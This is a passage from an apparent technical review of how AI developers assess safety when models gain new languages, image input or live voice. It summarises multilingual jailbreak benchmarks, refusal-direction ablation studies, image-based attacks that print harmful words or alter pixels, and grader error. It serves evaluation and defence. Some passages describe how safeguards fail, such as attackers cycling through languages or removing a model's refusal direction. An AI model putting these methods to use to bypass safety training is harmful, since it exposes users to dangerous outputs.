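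An average failure rate across languages doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who can choose the worst language available. Prediction errors also matter more when estimating that risk. Suppose a developer predicts a 5% failure rate for each of 100 untested languages, and its predictions are typically off by 3 points in either direction. The errors mostly cancel in the average. But if they are independent and normally distributed, the worst of the 100 languages would have a failure rate of about 12.5%, and an attacker could find it by trying one language after another.

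### Separating the causes of a failure

Predicting a failure rate would be easier if testers knew why failures happen. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the student is a language model, the question is a harmful request, and a safe answer counts as correct:

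P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | How robust the model's safety is overall | Model |
| δ | How far the model's safety in this language departs from θ | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to answer safely in English | Request |
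| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general | Language |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language than β and γ imply | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are zero there. For a model with θ = 2 and a request with β = 0 and α = 1, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 0.88. In a language with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0, it falls to σ(1.5), or 0.82. If this request also has τ = 1.5 in that language, the probability falls to σ(0), or 0.50.

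The contrast is larger at the study's average α of 2.72, where the three probabilities are 99.6%, 98.3% and 50%. A language can therefore look almost as safe as English on most requests even if responses to a few fail half the time.

A developer can use results in other languages to estimate α, θ and β in the formula, but not the untested language's δ, γ and τ, which are the three terms that describe how it differs from English.

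### What 1.9 million answers showed

Zhang and colleagues sent the 315 MultiJail requests to 61 model configurations in ten languages, ten times each, and used GPT-5.2 to grade the 1.9 million answers. The configurations came from 16 models in five families, each run at up to four randomness settings, so the study tested far fewer than 61 independent models. Most of the 16 were smaller, cheaper versions such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

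The 22 configurations that were least safe in English were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration per model, six of the 16 models were least safe in English. The Grok models together gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali requests.

Failure to understand the language doesn't explain the Grok result. Only 2.2% of the Grok models' answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese showed such a failure, and removing them changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point. A developer who applied these models' English scores to Bengali would have overestimated the danger. Many GPT configurations tended to be least safe in Swahili or Javanese, so applying their English scores to those languages would have underestimated it. A developer who doesn't know δ for a model can't tell whether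 its English score overstates or understates the danger in another language.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ, but it may still matter. Native speakers had translated MultiJail, so most of the translations were good, and a factor that varies little can't explain much variance. The automated measures of translation quality also agreed only weakly with native speakers' ratings. A few bad translations had large effects. For example, the Bengali version of a question about hot-wiring a car asked about warming one, and it had one of the highest τ values in the study. An answer about warming a car would be harmless, so that value may reflect a grading error as much as a safety failure.

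Language and type of harm together explained only 8.2% of the variance in τ, a more discouraging result for inference. Knowing that a request is in Swahili and concerns theft is little help in predicting whether it will be one of the unusually weak ones. But two patterns account for 53% of τ's variation across languages: some requests are harder in every other language than in English, and others are harder mainly in low-resource languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A request that does unusually badly in several tested languages is therefore a good one to try in a new language.

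### Ranking requests and predicting rates

Zhang and colleagues also checked how well their formula predicts answers they had left out when fitting it. They measured this with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the formula gives a randomly picked safe answer a higher probability of being safe than a randomly picked unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

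The AUC was 0.940 with a random fifth of the answers left out. With a whole language left out, it averaged 0.875 and ranged from 0.765 to 0.910 across languages. Including τ made no difference to the average in the second test, because estimating τ for a language requires data from that language. The formula succeeded by using data from the other nine languages to estimate which models are safer and which requests are harder.

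The formula did much better than the simpler methods in the comparison. The best of these used only each model's overall rate of safe answers and scored 0.701 for an unseen language. But the comparison left out an obvious method, which is to predict from how often models answered the same request safely in the other nine languages. That simple method might have done nearly as well as the formula.

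A developer can't infer the failure rate in a new language from a good AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. If the formula predicts failure rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for three requests whose true rates are 10%, 20% and 40%, it ranks them perfectly but underestimates every rate tenfold. The missing γ can cause this kind of error. When all requests have the same α, a higher γ makes them all more likely to fail but leaves their order unchanged. In the worked example, γ = 0.5 raised the failure rate from 12% to 18%, and γ = 2 would raise it to 50%.

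Even in the study's ten languages, the predicted and observed probabilities of a safe answer typically differed by 13.6 percentage points. Some of that difference is noise, and many of the errors would cancel out in an average over hundreds of requests. But outside the Grok family, every configuration had an overall unsafe rate below 12%, so errors of this size are large compared with the rates a safety case has to establish. The formula is more useful for choosing which requests to test in a new language than as a substitute for testing.

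### Whether ability is a guide

Researchers have had more success predicting actual scores for mathematics. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models matching school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They then predicted scores from features such as model size, the amount of web text in a language and the language's grammatical distance from English. For a language left out of the fitting, the predictions were within about 6.0 percentage points. Adding results from just ten problem templates in the new language cut the error to 4.19 points.

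An error of 6 points is small for a mathematics score but three times the size of a 2% failure rate. The formula explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the variation in how individual models depart from the general pattern. It can predict that models will do worse in Marathi than in Danish, but it is much less able to predict that a particular model is unusually weak in Marathi, which a safety case for that model would need.

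A model's ability in a language is also a poor substitute for safety data. Across 100 combinations of model and language, *XL-SafetyBench* found a correlation of −0.47 between general knowledge scores and attack success rates, so attacks tended to succeed less often where models knew more. After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. If a developer knows how safe a model is in general and how safe models tend to be in a language, the model's knowledge score in that language adds almost nothing to a prediction of its safety there.

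The Spanish results resemble the Korean and Arabic ones described earlier. The models scored nearly as well on knowledge in Spanish as in English (87.7% against 89.2%). But attacks succeeded more often in Spanish (48.3% against 34.5%), though the prompts again differed by country. Good ability scores are still useful because they make it less likely that a low rate of unsafe responses merely reflects a failure to understand the prompts.

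### A shared direction for refusal

Evidence about how a model works internally could support a stronger inference. If the same mechanism produces a model's refusals in every language, a good result in one language is a reason to expect good results in others.

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, called the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that removing this direction from chat models' activations mostly stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

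Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, repeated that English-language work in 14 languages and found that removing the refusal direction taken from English greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in all of them. Removing a direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more across languages. Because the researchers changed the model's activations and observed the effect on its behaviour, this is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation would be.

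Yet the same models, with nothing removed, differed greatly in how often they complied with harmful requests in different languages:

| Model | English | German | Korean | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

A model can therefore use the same refusal mechanism across languages and still be much less safe in some of them. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the refusal direction from the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The activations for the two kinds of request form clearly separate clusters in English but overlap more in other languages, so a harmful request in those languages may not move the activations far enough along the refusal direction to cause a refusal.

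Their measure of separation doesn't track safety well, though. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scored better than German, although both models complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and few in German. A developer who used this measure to decide which languages needed testing would have prioritized German over Yoruba.

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

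### The weak signal in four African languages

The literal and localised requests that Oppong and colleagues compared come from LoDNA, their dataset in four low-resource languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For each language, they calculated the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. They then measured how much of the English refusal direction this difference contained:

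retained share = (*r*ₑₙ · *r*ₗ) / (*r*ₑₙ · *r*ₑₙ)

*r*ₑₙ is the refusal direction in English, *r*ₗ is the corresponding difference in the other language, and the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. The share is 100% if harmful requests in Twi change the activations exactly as they do in English, and zero if the two changes have nothing in common.

Across the four languages and three of the models, 11 of the 12 shares for literal translations were below 10%, and six were slightly negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Results for localised requests were similar. Oppong and colleagues conclude that safety training in English doesn't reliably carry over to these languages, and they see the results as strong evidence against a single, language-independent representation of harm.

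This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Differences between the models explain little of the apparent contradiction, since both studies used Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, the share for a given language does vary between models. For Swahili, it was 27% in Llama, −1% in Qwen2.5 and −7% in Mistral.

The choice of languages probably explains more. Of the 14 languages Wang and colleagues used, 13 have a fair amount of text online, and the exception, Yoruba, behaved differently from the rest. All four LoDNA languages are low-resource.

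The two studies also measured different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether removing or adding the English direction changes what a model does in another language, while Oppong and colleagues tested whether harmful requests in that language produce the English signal without intervention. Removing or adding the direction can change a model's behavior in a language even if harmful requests in that language don't produce the signal.

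### Three more languages

A third study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), supports this explanation. It extended the work of Wang and colleagues to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests.

| Language | Unmodified model | English direction removed | English direction added |
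| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

The unmodified model complied with 4.9% of the requests in English. In Bashkir and Tajik it rarely refused, yet adding the English direction cut compliance by more than half. The model could therefore refuse in these languages, but the requests themselves seldom caused it to. (Adding the direction makes models refuse harmless English requests too, so the drop doesn't show that the model recognised the harm.)

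Ivanova also found that the signal can be in a different layer in each language. At layer 30, where the English direction was most effective, the Bashkir direction had almost nothing in common with it. The two were most alike at around layers 35 to 40, while the Tajik direction most resembled the English one at around layers 20 to 25. Oppong and colleagues' main figures come from layer 16 alone, so some of their low shares may reflect a signal that was stronger in other layers. They also warn that the models split Amharic text into many small fragments, which could distort the activations for reasons unrelated to safety.

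Ivanova concludes that directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably control refusals in any language tested, but the paper's figures are less clear. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, so that direction must have captured part of what the model uses to refuse. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. The study used one model, three languages and translations that no native speaker had checked, so it helps explain the earlier disagreement more than it establishes how common each pattern is.

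Together, the three studies suggest that a model's refusal mechanism works across many languages, but that its ability to recognize harm, which triggers refusal, depends much more on how well it has learned each language. Evidence that a model shares a refusal direction across languages is therefore not enough to show that it will refuse in an untested one.

### What internal evidence costs

A more useful sign might be how much of the whole refusal process two languages share. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of connected neurons that were more active when a model refused harmful requests than when it answered ordinary ones. They did this in English and nine other languages, then found the connections each language shared with English. Responses tended to be safer in languages that shared more connections.

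The researchers also disabled the shared connections in Qwen3 8B. On one test set, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 33% to 92%, while disabling the same number of connections at random had no effect. Disabling the full set of safety connections for each language, which includes the shared ones, raised the rate less, to 83%. The method evidently doesn't isolate safety cleanly, but the difference from disabling random connections is too large to dismiss.

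Measuring this overlap required 802 harmful requests and 1,000 ordinary ones in each language, along with suitable answers, which is more material than a direct test of the model's refusals would need. The other internal measures also require harmful and harmless requests in the target language, so a developer still has to obtain prompts in each new language, although measures based only on activations don't require grading answers in it. Internal measures are mainly useful for explaining a test result, for example by showing whether a model that fails in Bashkir has failed to recognise the harm.

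### What makes an inference stronger

A close relationship to a tested language helps most when the two also share a script. Belarusian is closely related to Russian and uses the same alphabet, and Qwen2.5 14B refused most harmful requests in it. Tajik is so close to Persian that speakers largely understand each other, but it uses Cyrillic letters instead of Arabic ones, and the model refused almost no harmful requests in it. Tajik also has much less digital text than Belarusian, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of script. Belonging to the same broad family helps much less. Twi and Swahili are both Niger-Congo languages, but in Llama, Twi retained 6% of the English signal and Swahili retained 27%. Migone's ranking of language families is no better a guide, because poor translations may have affected it.

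Results from several neighbouring languages are better evidence than a result from one, partly because they show how much neighbours differ. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark in four West African languages, reports that a model documented as 90% safe in English may comply with 45 to 65% of harmful requests in those languages. A developer who knew the compliance rates for three of the four could reasonably expect the model to be far less safe in the fourth than in English, but could easily misjudge the fourth rate by 10 points or more.

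Training a safeguard on several languages can also make its performance in other languages more predictable. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier trained on 2 to 12 languages and tested on 20. It performed about as well in languages it wasn't trained on as in its training languages, and most of the improvement came from increasing the number of training languages from two to four. This is encouraging for classifiers that are separate from the chatbot, but the languages tested were a small selection, and the result doesn't show that a chatbot's own refusals carry over equally well.

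The best way to strengthen any of this evidence is to run a small test in the new language. The table shows how many randomly chosen harmful requests a tester needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

| True failure rate | Requests needed with a perfect grader | Requests needed if the grader misses half of unsafe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
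| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The case in the last column is plausible, since the grader in the joint government exercise missed more than half of the unsafe answers in Japanese. Even so, about 30 requests are enough to detect a gap as severe as those that Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba showed in open-weight models. The 75-prompt test in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* was part of a 100-prompt run in six languages, which took about two hours on one laptop, including translation and grading.

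A small test can't establish a low failure rate by itself, so evidence from other languages is most useful when the test is small. Suppose a developer thinks the failure rate in a new language is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After 30 safe answers out of 30, there is still a 22% chance that the rate is 5%. If good results in closely related languages had already lowered that chance to 10%, the same 30 answers would lower it to about 3%. Both calculations assume that the grader makes no mistakes and that the test requests represent what people will ask. The starting probabilities are a matter of judgement, so the developer should state them and say which languages they are based on.

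Including requests that the model handled unusually badly in other languages makes the test harder. The failure rate will then overestimate the rate for all requests, so a tester should report results for those requests separately from results for the random sample.

Such an inference also applies to only one version of a model. Lemofouet and colleagues describe research in which training a model on a new language weakened its existing safeguards, even though all the training data was harmless. A developer who trains a model to improve its Tajik would need to repeat the small test in Tajik and in the languages whose results supported the original inference.

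## Reassessing a model when image input is added

Adding image input to a model raises the same problem as adding a language, because users start sending a kind of input that the developer's existing safety results don't cover. Images also create risks that text doesn't, such as the model naming a stranger from a photograph.

### How a picture reaches the model

A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An image encoder, usually a separate network, divides a picture into small squares and produces a vector for each. Another component converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for text. The model then processes the image vectors together with the typed question and writes its answer. Some developers attach an encoder to an already trained text model, while others train one model on text and images from the start.

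Safety training on text teaches a model to refuse harmful wording, but a photograph of bleach with the question "Should I drink this?" contains none. To refuse, the model has to recognise the bottle, connect it with "this" and see the danger. Even then, its internal activity may differ from what the typed words "drink bleach" would produce, so it may not refuse. A filter that checks only typed text will not flag the question either. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models still make safety decisions mainly through text, often English, even when they accept pictures.

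### What OpenAI retested for GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023 but held back image input, and its safety report covered only text. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which covers the version that accepts images, followed in September. In the meantime, Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people, tried the model with nearly 200 users and later with 16,000, and over a thousand other early testers also used it. OpenAI sampled their requests and found questions about diagnoses, treatments and people in photographs, which helped it decide what to test.

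| Risk | What OpenAI did | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typed harmful requests | Reran its refusal tests | Equivalent to the text model, with no figures given |
| Requests for illicit advice using pictures | Measured refusals after further training | 97.2% refused |
| Harmful text shown as a screenshot | Tested the model together with a separate refusal system | 100% refused |
| Identifying people | Used photographs of celebrities, politicians and employees | Over 98% refused |
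| Judging character or occupation from appearance | Trained the model to refuse | 100% refused |
| Locating photographs | Used public datasets | Usually no more precise than the city |
| Medical images | Asked medically trained testers to try it | Inconsistent answers, so OpenAI declared it unfit for medical use |
| Weapons and self-replication | Carried over the text assessment | No new result |

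OpenAI created training examples by replacing harmful phrases in typed requests with pictures, such as a knife for the word "kill", and it extended some of its GPT-4 tests in the same way. A model trained on such examples will probably do well on similar tests, so the refusal rates are weaker evidence of how it responds to ordinary photographs.

The perfect score on screenshots applies to the model and the refusal system together. OpenAI also added a tool that reads any text in a picture and passes it to a text filter. This protects users only if both the tool and the filter work in the language of that text, and the card doesn't list the languages they handle.

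OpenAI restricted requests about people more tightly than requests about places. The model was supposed to refuse to identify anyone, state their age or race, or draw conclusions about them that the picture didn't support. The card's list of refusals doesn't include working out where a photograph was taken. Blind testers objected to the limits on faces, because a sighted person can see what someone looks like without asking. OpenAI said it was working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. The card doesn't report how often the model refused harmless questions about people, so it doesn't show how much useful help blind users lost because of the restriction.

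The most questionable decision was to reuse the text assessment for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI said that image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities" in these areas, but it reported no test of this. According to the same card, testers found that the model could extract complex information from scientific images, but that it made frequent mistakes and misidentified drugs from diagrams of their chemical structure. OpenAI was probably right about that model, but its argument depended partly on the model being bad at the task, so it would need to be checked again for a better model. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) described most of its dangerous-capability tests as focusing on text and vision.

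### Harmful words in a picture

Shi and colleagues presented the same harmful themes in three types of image: pictures without words, printed words on a plain background, and both together. The typed question with each image was fairly harmless by itself. Across 11 open-weight models and 10 languages, the average rate of unsafe answers was 21% for wordless pictures, 35% for printed words and 40% for the combination.

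The models may have given fewer unsafe answers to wordless pictures partly because they didn't understand them. Printing the theme made it easier to understand and act on. The effect also varied between models. When words replaced the picture, unsafe answers from InternVL3.5, a Chinese model, rose from 17% to 35%, while those from Llama 3.2 rose only from 19% to 22%. A developer who tests only with wordless pictures could therefore badly underestimate the risk for one model and be nearly right about another.

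### Harm from the combination

In *MSTS* (2025), Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues wrote 400 requests whose danger is clear only when the text and picture are combined, as in the bleach example. People judged the answers of ten models available in August 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no unsafe answers. The unsafe share was 1.0% for GPT-4o and between 2.5% and 14.0% for seven open-weight models.

Each request also had a text-only version that named the object in the picture. MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the requests with pictures and 2.5% of the text-only versions. GPT-4o's rate was 1.0% for both. Because the two versions made the same request, this is good evidence that the picture itself made MiniCPM less safe.

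On average, 28.5% of the open-weight models' answers were what Röttger and colleagues call "safe by accident". These answers were misreadings of the request, clarifying questions or descriptions of the picture, so they were harmless even though the model had not detected any danger.

Misreading a picture doesn't always make an answer safe, however. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, translated 320 of the requests and tested five newer models on a sample. They found 38 answers in which a model had clearly misidentified the picture. Of these, 25 were safe but useless, 9 were unsafe and 4 were safe and useful. (In one of the last group, a model mistook a 10,000-yen note for a fictional 100,000-yen one and still warned against counterfeiting.)

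Across the five models, adding a picture to the request left the share of unsafe answers at about 11% but lowered the share of safe and useful answers from about 67% to 48%. Gemini 3 Flash had a small but statistically significant rise in unsafe answers that doesn't show in the average. For the open-weight models, the main effect was that helpful warnings became curt or irrelevant replies, which matters a good deal when the person is asking about suicide.

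### Deliberately altered images

An attacker can also change a picture's pixels so that the encoder produces misleading vectors, though a person may see nothing unusual. A tool that looks for printed words won't detect this. OpenAI's 2023 card cites early research on such attacks, but its refusal rates come from tests with screenshots and substituted pictures, so they aren't evidence about this risk.

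MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a jailbreak test that measures how much less safe a model becomes under attack. It tried the image part of version 0.5 on five models with 400 requests. It keeps the attacks secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they include altered images.

The automated grader is also inaccurate, with a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If these are the shares of unsafe answers it marks safe and of safe answers it marks unsafe, the measured loss of safety would be about 53% of the true loss (0.829 − 0.297). A model that became 20 percentage points less safe under attack would appear about 11 points less safe.

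### Safety lost during image training

Training a text model further on images can weaken refusals it learned earlier, even for requests without a picture. To detect this, a tester has to send the same typed requests to the model before and after image training. *MSTS* compares typed requests with requests that include a picture on the finished model, which measures the effect of the input type, not the effect of image training.

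OpenAI retested typed requests on GPT-4V and found that it refused them as well as its text model did. But GPT-4's original training data included images, so the result is weak evidence about models whose developers add an image encoder later. If the developer trains only the encoder and the converter, and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, the model's behaviour on typed requests can't change. If the developer also trains the language model, the old text results need rechecking in every language they covered, because English tests might miss a loss in Swahili.

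### Images with questions in other languages

Noe and colleagues compared answers to images with English questions and images with Japanese ones, using 80 requests per model:

| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Japanese | Safe and useful, English | Safe and useful, Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.0% | 6.2% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 3.8% | 10.0% | 96.2% | 47.5% |
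| InternVL3 | 11.2% | 23.8% | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| LLM-JP-4-VL | 18.5% | 7.5% | 46.2% | 5.0% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were about as safe in Japanese as in English, though somewhat less useful. LLM-JP-4-VL, a Japanese model, looks safer in Japanese mainly because it often answered with little more than "no". The comparison is preliminary because one researcher graded all the English answers, while several people graded the Japanese ones. A filter also blocked some requests to GPT-5.

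*MSTS* found a larger gap for MiniCPM. On 200 requests per language, it gave unsafe answers to 3.0% in English and 36.5% in Hindi, often because it began its Hindi replies with "yes". Another 56% of its Hindi answers were safe by accident, and it recognised the danger in the remaining 7.5%. Hindi accounts for most of the difference between English and the other languages, although Röttger and colleagues describe the model as generally less safe outside English. The unsafe rate averaged 4.7% across the nine other non-English languages, and was lower in Chinese and Spanish than in English. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to these requests in any of the 11 languages.

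Shi and colleagues found that the gap between languages can depend on whether the harm is in the typed question or the picture. They compared English and Chinese with eight other languages, including German, Arabic and Finnish. When the question was harmful, the average unsafe rate was 44% in English and Chinese and 48% in the others. When the harm was mainly in the picture, the order reversed, with 34% in English and Chinese and 32% in the others. They suggest that the models understood pictures better when the question was in English or Chinese. These average gaps are small, but Qwen3-VL's was 12 points for harmful questions and only 3 for harmful pictures. A language gap measured with harmful text therefore does not reliably predict the gap with harmful pictures.

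None of these studies covers a language with very little text online. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) extends the testing to deliberate attacks. It covers four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in US English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images, and concludes that a model's weak points depend on the language.

### What developers report

The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cards compared earlier do not name a language for any image test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* does not name one either. It reports changes from Gemini 2.5 Flash of 2.3 points on the image test, 3.1 on text and 0.1 across languages.

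### AILuminate Multimodal

MLCommons is trying to fill this gap. Its existing AILuminate benchmarks test text safety in English, French and Chinese but use images only in English jailbreak tests, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. In February 2026, MLCommons presented early findings from an unfinished multilingual image benchmark at the AI summit in New Delhi. Its *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives that summer as the planned date for a first release.

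MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* lists Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese among the languages under study. Partners in each region are adapting 12 categories of harm to local laws and customs. The categories cover physical, non-physical and context-dependent dangers.

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, July 2026) describes the resulting dataset of 6,448 requests from Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, in eight languages including English. Most fall under hate speech, non-violent crime or a miscellaneous category, where local context matters most. Local teams wrote the requests, usually in English, and native speakers translated them. The benchmark scores safety and cultural appropriateness separately. For example, advising someone to pack an e-cigarette for Singapore is unsafe because possession is illegal there. Recommending a clock as a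 gift for a Chinese colleague is safe but inappropriate, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending a funeral.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers from three unnamed open-weight models, with English first and the local language second:

| Place and local language | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 5% / 18% | 5% / 5% | 18% / 62% |
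| India, Hindi | 16% / 7% | 3% / 0% | 17% / 46% |
| India, Tamil | 16% / 17% | 3% / 13% | 17% / 55% |
| Singapore, Tamil | 20% / 14% | 3% / 19% | 24% / 64% |
| Singapore, Malay | 20% / 3% | 3% / 7% | 24% / 19% |
| South Korea, Korean | 10% / 13% | 20% / 24% | 57% / 46% |
| Pakistan, Urdu | 0% / 0% | 6% / 0% | 0% / 12% |
| Taiwan, Chinese | 17% / 0% | 6% / 6% | 6% / 12% |

Model C, the smallest, was much less safe in Bengali, Hindi and Tamil than in English. Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Parrish and colleagues describe the scores as covering the whole dataset, but the unrounded figures fit samples of only about 15 to 30 answers in most languages. Model B's Hindi score, for instance, could be 0 out of 29.

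The low scores are also less reassuring than they look, because the automated grader missed 61 to 68% of the violations that people found on the safer models. If a grader catches only 35% of unsafe answers and never flags a safe one, a measured violation rate of 5% means a true rate of about 14%. Noe and colleagues found a similar problem in Japanese, where GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash caught about a third of the unsafe answers with the picture and about a quarter without it. Giving them a good answer for comparison raised this to between 48% and 70%, but GPT-4o then wrongly flagged more safe answers, including curt ones.

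### A checklist for assessors

When a developer adds image input, an assessor can sort the existing evidence and the new risks as follows:

| Evidence or risk | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| **Text evidence that can carry over** | |
| Refusals of typed requests | Accept the old results if the language model's parameters haven't changed. Otherwise, repeat a sample in every language covered. |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge | Treat the old result as a minimum, since pictures may add to what the model can do. |
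| **Tests to rerun with images** | |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Replace key words with pictures, and show whole requests as printed text in each script. |
| Over-refusal | Include harmless pictures of people, medicines and kitchen knives. |
| Dangerous capabilities | Repeat tasks in which a photograph or diagram would help. |
| Filters and graders | Check them against human judgements, with the picture visible, in each language. |
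| **Risks that need new tests** | |
| Harm from the combination | Pair harmless text with harmless pictures, and count answers that are safe by accident separately. |
| Privacy | Test for naming people, inferring their traits and locating photographs. |
| Medical images | Have clinicians check the answers, and repeat each question. |
| Altered images | Test attacks on the encoder as well as printed text. |
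| Local dangers | Use local objects and laws, with questions written in the local language. |

Testing could sensibly start with the languages that have the most users and those in which the model was weakest at refusing typed requests. Detecting a 10% failure rate takes 29 requests with a perfect grader, but 85 if the grader catches only 35% of unsafe answers.

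## Reassessing a model when live voice is added

A developer that adds live voice to a model has to decide which safety results from text tests still apply, as with pictures. This depends on how the developer connects speech to the language model.

### Two designs

In a chained design, a speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The French company Mistral released tools of this kind in October 2026. *Voxtral 3* (Fernandez, 2026) states that developers can change the language model without rebuilding the recogniser or synthesiser.

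In a direct design, the language model takes in the sound itself. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure, in which an encoder turns the sound into vectors and a projector converts them for the language model, much as is done for pictures. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single network that takes in text, images and sound and can also produce speech.

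### What text evidence is worth in each

The language model in a chain receives text, so its typed results apply to every request that the recogniser transcribes correctly. Let *u* be the unsafe rate for typed requests, *m* the share of spoken requests whose meaning the recogniser changes, and *v* the unsafe rate for those. The unsafe rate for speech is then

(1 − *m*)*u* + *mv*

If *u* is 1% and *m* is 5%, the rate must lie between 0.95% and 5.95%, whatever *v* is. For callers whose accent raises *m* to 30%, the upper limit rises to 30.7%, and the typed results do little to narrow the range. The calculation is also valid only if people speak much as they type, and they often don't. For example, in Mistral's demonstration, the caller corrects a reference number halfway through saying it.

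Word error rate, the usual measure of a recogniser, is a poor substitute for *m* because it counts every word equally. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared two recognisers on 300 English workplace recordings. Both had word error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87.3% of important details, such as dates and phone numbers, and the other 78.8%. In a safety test, important details might include a dose or the word "not".

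Each part of a chain also has its own list of languages. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* describes real-time conversations in more than 50 languages. Fernandez lists 50 languages for transcribing recordings, 45 languages and dialects for live transcription, and 35 languages for generated speech. A fully spoken conversation using only Mistral's parts is therefore possible in at most 35 languages, and the safety evidence covers only those in which someone has also tested the language model.

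An ordinary transcript leaves out tone. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* gives the example of a bank's voice agent asking whether a customer recognises a suspicious payment. A confident "yes" and a hesitant one look the same in writing but may mean different things. A model that processes audio directly could pick up the hesitation, though some of the systems Hugging Face describes still relied mainly on the words.

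For a direct model, results from typed tests are a reason to expect it to refuse spoken requests too, but they don't show how high the failure rate in speech could be. If the developer retrained the language model, the typed results also need rechecking, as they do after image training.

| Text evidence | Chain | Direct speech model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals of typed requests | Apply to correctly transcribed requests | Need a matching test in speech |
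| Tests of dangerous knowledge | Apply if the language model is the same | Need a repeat if the developer retrained the model |
| Text filters | Check the same transcript that the model receives | Check a separate transcript, which may differ from what the model made of the sound |
| Accent, noise, tone and interruption | No evidence | No evidence |

A model that takes audio directly can understand a harmful request that its filter misses, as some models do with ciphers. If the speech recogniser turns the request into nonsense, the filter checks only that nonsense, while the model may have understood the original. In a chain, where the model works from the recogniser's transcript, it receives the same nonsense as the filter.

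### Speaking before the answer is complete

A text service can hold back an answer until a filter has checked all of it, but a voice service that did this would leave long silences. GPT-4o replies to speech after 0.32 seconds on average, about as quickly as a person, so a check that added half a second would more than double the wait.

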